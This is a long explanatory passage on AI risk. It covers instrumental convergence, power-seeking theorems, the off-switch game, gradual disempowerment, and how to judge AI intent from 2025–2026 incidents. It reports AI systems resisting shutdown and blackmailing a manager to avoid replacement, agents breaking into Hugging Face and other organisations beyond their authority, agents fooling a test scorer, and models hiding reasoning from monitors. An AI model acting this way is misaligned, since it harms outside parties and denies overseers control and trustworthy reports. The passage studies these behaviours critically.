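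Of all respondents, 65.3% wanted AI held responsible, but only 20.2% thought it could tell right from wrong. So at least 45% wanted it held responsible without agreeing that it could, and at least 21% wanted it held responsible while denying that it could. These answers make little sense by the usual standards of blame, because people don't hold a toddler responsible for breaking a vase.

The most likely explanation is that many respondents wanted somebody to answer for the damage and took "AI" to include the company behind it. Eom and colleagues didn't offer developers or users as alternatives, so their figures can't confirm this. But Dreksler and colleagues found that strong majorities of the public and of researchers favoured holding AI accountable even when the question specified that the system had subjective experience. At least some people therefore seem willing to blame the machine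 itself.

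## How could a system with no ill will still harm people?

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a robot with the harmless goal of winning at chess would still be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. The robot bears no one ill will, but it can't win games while it is broken or off, so it has a reason to protect itself. His later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It might also make copies of itself, because losing one copy matters less when others are running.

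Bostrom listed five means that would serve almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π would calculate more of them if it survived, kept that goal, thought faster and had more computers. Russell's robot, which can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, is a simple example of this instrumental convergence. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom found the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about.

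LeCun's point about the delivered coffee doesn't apply to every limited goal. Bostrom imagined a machine that had to make 32 paper clips. After making them, it could recount them in case of a mistake, then acquire more resources for further checks. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the machine would carry on as long as checking had no downside and no other action served its goal better. The example suggests adding a penalty for each check, since even a small one would eventually outweigh the benefit.

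Bostrom thought an agent's situation would affect which of the five means it sought and how much it would give up for them. An agent that can get reliable advice from someone else gains little from extra intelligence, and one with equally powerful rivals may find little left to take. He was most worried about a machine without rivals. If its goal were to calculate digits of π, it might cooperate with people while that helped, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more digits without them.

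### Why an agent might stay on whatever its goal

A simple model shows how an agent could have reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody knows what it wants. Suppose the agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among *n* others. Each outcome has a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties practically never happen. The agent picks the outcome with the highest value.

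There are *n* + 1 outcomes, and each has the same chance of having the highest value. Being off is therefore best with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which gives

*P*(staying on is best) = 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

The agent in this model has no fear of death, but staying on lets it choose the best of several alternatives, each of which beats being off only half the time. The probability that staying on is better than being off is 50% with one alternative, 75% with three and 90% with nine.

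Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked whether the worry about power-seeking machines was just anthropomorphism, as critics such as LeCun and Pinker had suggested. They studied Markov decision processes, mathematical worlds where an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The agent plans perfectly, though it may value future rewards less than immediate ones.

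They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the agent's current state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward it can collect from that state onward, including *R*(*s*). The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

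If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

The theorems don't depend on drawing rewards at random. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the values 10, 4, 2 and 1 to being off and three alternatives. Being off gets the 10 in only 6 of them, so staying on is better in 75%. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for many larger worlds. Roughly, if the options one choice opens up contain a copy of everything another choice offers, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

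They concluded that perfect planners would tend to avoid shutdown, and conjectured that such planners would also gather resources to other agents' detriment. They left extending the theory to trained systems for future work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the mathematics to agents that plan slightly less than perfectly, which answers the objection that no real machine plans perfectly. The paper doesn't show which goals a real machine would have.

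### Training does not pick goals at random

The 75% figure depends on each outcome being equally likely to be the best. If training makes an agent value obeying a shutdown order above everything else in 95 cases out of 100, the agent will resist in the other 5, however many alternatives it has. The probability of resistance therefore depends on training and can't be calculated by counting outcomes.

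The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in two papers. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) points out that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgement. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives the example of an old lady crossing the street, whom Thorstad would rather help than rob. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of these crimes. But adding more possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his values weren't picked at random from those rearrangements.

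Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the options. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. Suppose the agent in the simple model above has three ways of staying active in the world and nine dreams. The best of the 12 outcomes is then a dream with probability 9/12, so the reasoning that gave a 75% chance of resisting shutdown gives a 75% chance of entering Dreamland.

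Defenders of the theorems could accept this result, but then engineers would have an easy way to make machines safe. They could instead reply that any sensible agent would see the nine dreams as much the same as being off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but defenders who make it can no longer claim that counting outcomes can predict what an agent will do.

These objections seriously weaken the theorems as predictions, but they weaken Russell's example less because it involves no counting. Training can also produce goals that nobody chose, as it did with the CoinRun agent. In an online comment, Elstner accepts that Turner's theorems describe a range of possible agents, but points to work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them toward particular trained agents. Thorstad had already argued that Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 paper covers keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but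 not seeking power.

### From wanting power to taking over

Thorstad's 2026 paper separates three claims that people often run together. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents will seek power. The third and strongest is that they will seek so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

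The same applies to the coffee robot if it has more than one goal. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to delivering coffee and −50 to disobeying a shutdown order. Resisting shutdown and delivering the coffee would total −40, while obeying would total 0, so the robot lets the person switch it off. Russell's argument therefore applies only to a machine that gives too little weight to everything except its task.

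Turner and colleagues' theorems fall well short of showing that an AI would try to take control from humans. An agent can resist people without trying to control them, as a cat does when it hides from the carrier. Thorstad notes that an agent with power in Turner and colleagues' sense is one that is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include saving the whales.

A takeover also requires more than a machine that wants power. Thorstad discusses a version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

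1. People will become able to build powerful AI agents.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Agents with the goals their makers intended will be much harder to build than agents with other goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the badly aligned agents will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. That outcome will be a catastrophe.

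Each of the six steps assumes that the earlier ones are true. As an illustration, suppose each has an 80% chance of being true, given those before it. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so someone can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will often have slightly wrong goals, but argues that a machine that values people drinking green tea a little too much would not be dangerous. The argument works only if machines give far too little weight to people. In Russell's best-known illustration, someone asks an AI to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives tumours to every living person so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. Like Pinker, he also thinks that many of these arguments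 assume machines that are both too clever and too foolish.

GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but the answer is weaker evidence of how a more capable agent would act during a long task. As Thorstad says, the simple systems behind many published examples of misplaced goals are also a poor guide to later systems. That is a reason to doubt reassuring conclusions as well as alarming ones. He is right that the strongest claim needs its own argument, but a danger can deserve precautions before anyone has shown it to be likely. Companies also run many copies of the same model, so a serious mistake in training could affect all of them at once.

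### What randomly chosen desires would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis under assumptions that should favour it. He sets aside his doubts about random goals and asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would probably do if her desires were drawn at random. He notes that being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, yet few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay her.

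In a one-off choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This agrees with the simple model, where staying on has a 50% chance of being best if *n* is 1. But Gallow finds three biases.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. If the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so does the value of a sure thing. The value of a fair coin toss between two outcomes has a standard deviation of only σ√(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71σ, because a good outcome and a bad one partly cancel out. Sure things are therefore more often the best or worst option on the list. Gallow sees no reason to think this favours gathering resources or getting smarter, since either could make Sia's future harder to predict.

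She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she could choose either of two prizes if she kept her present desires, but would take the first if she changed them. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives her a third outcome, in which she has the first prize and different desires. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times out of three.

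Finally, Sia tends to choose actions that leave her more choices later. If someone offers her ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one, she will decline the first 90% of the time. But a preference for more choices is different from a preference for survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with playing the round, so random desires usually favour it.

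Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome. Eliminating people might leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents create decisions for her to make. His result is convincing for random desires, but real desires won't be random, and that could make the danger smaller or larger. Developers can train a machine to accept correction, which could reduce the danger. But they also want agents that can run a warehouse for years, and such an agent has more use for survival and resources than one that fetches milk.

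*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that an agent doesn't fail to pursue a goal by dropping it. A woman who gives up her ambition to be a concert pianist isn't irrational when she stops practising, because she no longer has the ambition. This is a good point about what rationality requires, but a machine that ranks its actions by their predicted effect on its present goal would still give a low rank to actions that would make it lose that goal.

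In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions what it means for an action to promote a goal. It may mean making the goal more probable, but whether an action does that depends on what it is compared with. Buying a second oven makes a bakery more likely to fill its orders than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than spending the money on another baker would. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports the form of convergence in which machines with very different goals would all rank the same dangerous plans highly. A machine can still choose between plans without a theory of promotion.

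### When a machine has reason to let people switch it off

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, looked for a way to give a machine a positive reason to accept shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the robot aims to do whatever is best by the person's preferences but is unsure how much the person would value the action.

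Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is and can switch the robot off, which is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the person in charge, because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

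A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting for a person's approval. If it is sure the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth +10. Even a small delay or a small chance that the person makes a mistake would then make acting better. The robot might also be certain and wrong, and it would then have no reason to let anyone correct it.

People do make mistakes. Let *p* be the probability the robot gives to the action being good, and *e* the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. The two options are then worth:

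Acting = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

Waiting = 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

Waiting is better than acting only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be if it acts alone (*e* < 1 − *p*).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
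| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If a person errs 10% of the time, the robot has no reason to wait for their decision once it is 90% confident in its own. People would sometimes want this, since a driverless car shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler in the back seat tells it to. But the robot decides how far to trust the person, and if it underestimates them or overestimates itself, it will ignore them when they are right.

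*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version of the problem where the person communicates a preference and the robot interprets it. A fully rational person can always rely on the off switch. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. The paper recommends against building AI on machine learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

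The game assumes that the robot is trying to satisfy the person, so it describes how a safe machine might work but can't show that actual machines are safe. The coffee robot would gain nothing by waiting, because the person's knowledge of her own wishes wouldn't help it deliver the coffee. Even a robot that does try to satisfy people becomes less uncertain as it learns what they want, so its reason to defer could weaken as it becomes more capable.

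### Losing control without a machine that wants it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through ordinary incentives, even if no machine seeks power and there is no sudden leap in what AI can do. All three have served people partly because they need people. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, so workers can strike and taxpayers can make demands. If AI does most of the work, both groups lose much of that leverage.

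Suppose one haulage firm has a manager who approves every route, while another lets an AI system do it in seconds and charges less. Customers choose the cheaper firm, and the first firm either adopts the AI too or closes. Nobody has decided that people should stop running haulage, and the AI hasn't resisted anyone. Its off switch still works, but after a few years no firm can use it and stay in business, and perhaps nobody remembers how to plan the routes. Butler feared much the same slow dependence on machines.

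*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as unintentional. Many AI systems contribute to it, and no single event defines it. In the pathway the paper describes, AI becomes capable enough for widespread use and displaces people from their jobs, until they can't afford what they need to survive. Testing each system before release would do little to prevent this, so much of the paper's proposed remedy comes later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

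People who lose their jobs to AI may not lose political power. They can still vote, and a government could tax the firms that own the machines and share out the proceeds. Oil-rich countries are a rough comparison. Some of their governments depend little on taxpayers and ignore them, but Norway stayed democratic, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. If most people did lose power, they might lose it to a few owners who still controlled the machines rather than to AI.

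*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including Kulveit and colleagues', points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose power. That is a strong assumption over a long period. Progress might stall, or voters who were losing their jobs might slow it down, and they would have more time to notice and respond than in a sudden takeover.

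Kulveit and colleagues agree that people could prevent the outcome, but think it would take regulation, international coordination and new research. Noticing the problem might not be enough, because a haulage firm that recognises the danger still loses its customers if it acts alone, and a country that restricts AI may worry about falling behind its rivals. So the argument depends on whether people can cooperate before they lose the means to do so, and past experience offers evidence for both answers.

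### What each argument needs besides capability

| Argument | Premises beyond capability |
|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | The machine keeps pursuing an outcome for which survival or resources are useful, and gives too little weight to the people it harms or disobeys |
| Power-seeking theorems, used as a prediction | The machine plans almost perfectly, and training leaves its likely goals spread widely over the possible outcomes |
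| Off-switch game, as a case for safety | The machine aims at what the person wants, remains unsure what that is, and trusts the person to err less often than it would |
| Gradual disempowerment | Handing work to AI pays, people lose leverage when others no longer need their work, and institutions fail to make up for it |

Experiments on AI systems can at least partly test the premises about a machine's goals, but not those of gradual disempowerment, which concern how firms, voters and governments behave. Better-behaved machines might even make that danger worse, because people would hand over more work to AI they could trust.

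## What have AI systems done so far, and does it show intent?

In 2025, an AI model in a simulated company threatened to expose a manager's affair because he was about to shut it down. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test. Causes other than hostility could produce this behaviour, even though both cases look like machines turning on people.

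A system might harm someone because the harm helps it complete a task. It might be imitating a character, since the text it learned from includes many villains. Or it might have made a mistake. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the situation.

| Explanation | What to expect when the situation changes |
|---|---|
| Hostility | The harm continues even when it gains the system nothing else |
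| A pursued task | The harm stops if the system has a harmless way to succeed, or no task that the harm would serve |
| An imitated character | The harm comes and goes with cues about the part the system is playing |
| An error | The harm serves no outcome, and the system doesn't work around obstacles to it |

Behaviour is evidence of hostility only if a hostile system is more likely to produce it than the alternatives are:

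odds of hostility afterwards = odds beforehand × *P*(behaviour, if hostile) ÷ *P*(behaviour, if not hostile)

A shocking act can be weak evidence of hostile intent if models that aren't hostile would often do the same thing. Suppose, using invented percentages, that someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is hostile, then sees it blackmail a man when it has no other way to finish its work. If 90% of hostile models would do that, but so would 80% of the others, the chance rises only to 1.1%. If they instead see the model hurt someone for no gain, which perhaps 50% of hostile models and 1% of the others would do, the chance rises to about a third.

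### What a model writes, and what goes on inside it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. It can reveal a motive, but not reliably. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the right answer into test questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned them in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of those cases. So if a chain of thought shows no hostile motive, that is only weak evidence that the model had none. Training can make the problem worse. When developers monitored the reasoning to prevent cheating, models seemed to learn to leave their intentions out of it.

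Researchers can also look inside a model for a pattern of activity that accompanies some behaviour, then strengthen or weaken the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. This can identify a cause that never appears in the model's written output, but researchers still have to interpret what the pattern represents.

After a real incident, METR wants investigators to ask whether the agent took active steps to deceive people and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR also wants them to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

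### Blackmail in a staged company

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on 16 leading models from several developers. Each model worked for an invented company, where it could access sensitive information and send emails by itself. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the companies gave the models only harmless business goals. Anthropic then introduced a threat to replace the model, or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

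In the best-known version, the model found emails showing that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair without being prompted to act maliciously. Anthropic reported blackmail in 96% of runs for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier form of the scenario had appeared in the safety report for Claude 4, and Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that it attracted a lot of media attention.

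These rates are a poor guide to how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's account, the story ruled out other ways to meet the goal and put strong pressure on the model. In their Doomsday packet, Hou and colleagues include Anthropic's statement that it knew of no such case in real use at the time.

Another Anthropic experiment, in which models could leak secret blueprints to a competitor, gives better evidence about motive. The models almost never leaked them when Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, although a model that wanted to hurt the company still could have. This suggests that the models that did leak them were trying to stay in service or protect a goal, as instrumental convergence would predict.

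Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the manager in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was just performing for its testers. But Anthropic couldn't assign these judgements at random, and the model may have been more likely to call the situation real in runs where it was already going to choose blackmail. Either way, good behaviour in a test that a model recognises is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, which is a growing concern with newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

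### Training that produced a villain

Betley and colleagues (2025) found hostile behavior in models without setting up any conflict. They further trained finished models on examples in which an assistant responds to requests for help with code that has security flaws, without disclosing them. Afterwards, the models also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

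*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same effect, describes two controls. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational, so the flaws in the code can't have been the whole cause. In the educational examples the assistant was helping someone learn, while in the examples that led to hostility it was quietly sabotaging the person who had asked for help. A plausible explanation is that the models had learned from human writing what sort of character would do this, and took on that character's other traits.

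Measurements inside GPT-4o support this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers identified a pattern of activity that was strongest in text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

These models came closer to hostile intent than the blackmailers did, because their hostility toward humanity served no other goal. However, most of GPT-4o's answers were still normal, and saying that AI should enslave people is very different from trying to make it happen. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster tells us nothing fundamental about what he believes or wants. But we can also see how an actor behaves offstage. A model that acted like a villain in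 every situation and had the tools to do harm would meet this report's definition of hostile intent, however it had learned to act that way.

### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

If models learn characters from text, people's fears about AI could help produce the behaviour they fear. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four small language models whose training text differed in its coverage of AI. All four were trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text.

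One model learned from ordinary text. Another learned from text filtered to remove most documents about AI, along with unflattering ones about intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly when the stakes were high, while the other's showed them behaving well.

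The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
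| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would produce the bad option half the time, so the 45% and 51% may reflect guesswork as much as bad character. The extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by only 6 points, and only on the scenarios they covered. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral discussion, so this result can't show how much hostile stories contributed. Examples of good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the invented documents didn't cover.

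Tice and colleagues then trained their models further, as companies do before release. After this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

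There is some evidence that what people write about AI affects how it behaves, but little support for the idea that *Terminator* will bring about the future it depicts. The models tested were much smaller than commercial ones, and they chose between written options rather than taking action. The results also suggest that a model can pick up a tendency to deceive people without having any grievance against them, and that developers can weaken this tendency by changing the text they train it on. Adding documents to the training text lowered average scores on tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points.

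### Lessons from the signing apes

Researchers call it "scheming" when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think many studies of scheming repeat the mistakes of earlier attempts to teach apes human language.

In the 1960s a chimpanzee called Washoe began learning sign language. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he systematically analysed recordings of Nim's signing, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim often just kept signing until he got what he wanted, as in one "sentence" of 16 signs that consisted entirely of requests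 for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper comparisons, using vague theories, and choosing words such as "pretending" that assume a mind. For example, people often say that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test designed to keep out bots. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, and some of those may have been ordinary mistakes.

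Summerfield and colleagues also think that a menacing story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as it can and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps working, the researchers may report that it resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. The model might waver in the same way, but nobody would interpret that as a threat to humanity.

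Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is strongest against claims about how often models scheme. A contrived experiment can still show how something can fail, as a crash test does. In response to likely objections, they concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI is improving quickly, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish before they have run every control. Another objection is that any sign of scheming should count because the possible consequences are so serious. They answer that the size of a danger shouldn't affect how people assess the evidence for it. This is right, though people can reasonably take precautions before the evidence is conclusive.

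They also argue that a model which does harm only when instructed is much less worrying than one that tends to scheme, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That is less reassuring if a criminal gives the instructions. The argument also depends on models staying within their instructions, which OpenAI's agents failed to do a year later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified weakness. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing an improvised message board. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted from 11 to 13 July.

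OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days, with access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had turned off Sol's usual safeguards against hacking for the test.

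The agents had found a way to produce the answers without completing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got their answers. The attack grew out of their attempts to fool the scorer. They targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of information about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and used AI to classify the reasons they gave in their chains of thought. An agent could give several reasons.

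| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons is a wish to hurt Hugging Face or anyone else. An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer also handed out some tasks in the attack, but it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. An agent that wanted to do damage would have had reason to continue. The attack was also unnecessary, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, because OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents feared.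 The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Indifference fits this incident better than malice or simple error. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One carried on with the explanation "task impossible, peers doing it". One refused to take part, another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

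The agents worked hard to deceive the automated scorer but seldom wrote about deceiving people. Exceptions included an agent that gave a harmful change to Hugging Face's software an innocent-looking description. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which doesn't fit the idea that each machine puts its own survival first. According to one researcher, the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they worked together so readily.

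The agents' pattern of behaviour is better evidence of intent than the tone of their messages, because a language model can imitate an excited person as easily as a villain. One agent responded to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" and wrote that it had found other agents, which could be read as a sign of conspiracy.

Part of Summerfield and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to this incident. Nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the investigators counted what hundreds of agents did instead of relying on a few quotations. The evidence still has serious gaps. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models involved, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run the research model again under different conditions, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The investigation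 didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The incident was serious even without malice. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell says that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. These accounts are compatible, because people can lose control of a system that has no hostile intent.

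### Other incidents of 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found these cases by searching 141,000 records, but missed a fourth because it relied on AI for the search. In the missed case, which dates from January, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, which made its task impossible. OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame for their incidents on operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so hard that they led agents to cheat.

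Anthropic's incidents therefore began with human error, but the models' part in them is harder to classify. A model was mistaken if it took a real organisation for part of the exercise, but if it recognised the organisation as real and attacked it anyway, it was indifferent, like many of the agents at Hugging Face. A successful break-in looks the same in both cases, so investigators need to know what information the model had.

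OpenAI's agents also left each other messages on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry pages, according to a Reuters investigation described by ITPro. This was closer to spam than to hacking, and the nuisance to the owners seems to have been a side effect of the agents trying to communicate.

The word "rogue" can also make an ordinary error sound like a rebellion. In March, NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reported that an agent had posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum without permission from the engineer using the agent. An employee followed the advice and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues for about two hours. The exposure was an accident, and a person who gave the same bad advice would probably have caused the same damage.

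In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This shows that the problem continued in a newer model after the summer's incidents. But a model can exceed its authority out of persistence, confusion or malice, and the finding doesn't show which was responsible.

The hardest case to explain became public on 18 November. Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI agent, after losing its working context, wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent will read. The agent may have reproduced the kind of attack it had learned to recognise,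 which would make this imitation or error. Secretly copying someone's email would look malicious in a person, but unused scripts from one incident are too little evidence to establish a motive.

Outsiders usually have even less information. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list, compiled by the AI security company Manifold Security, of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Manifold found that only 24% of the incidents had a full account of the root cause and only 12% had the exact model and version. Without those details, nobody outside the company involved can repeat the task under different conditions to see whether the harm persists.
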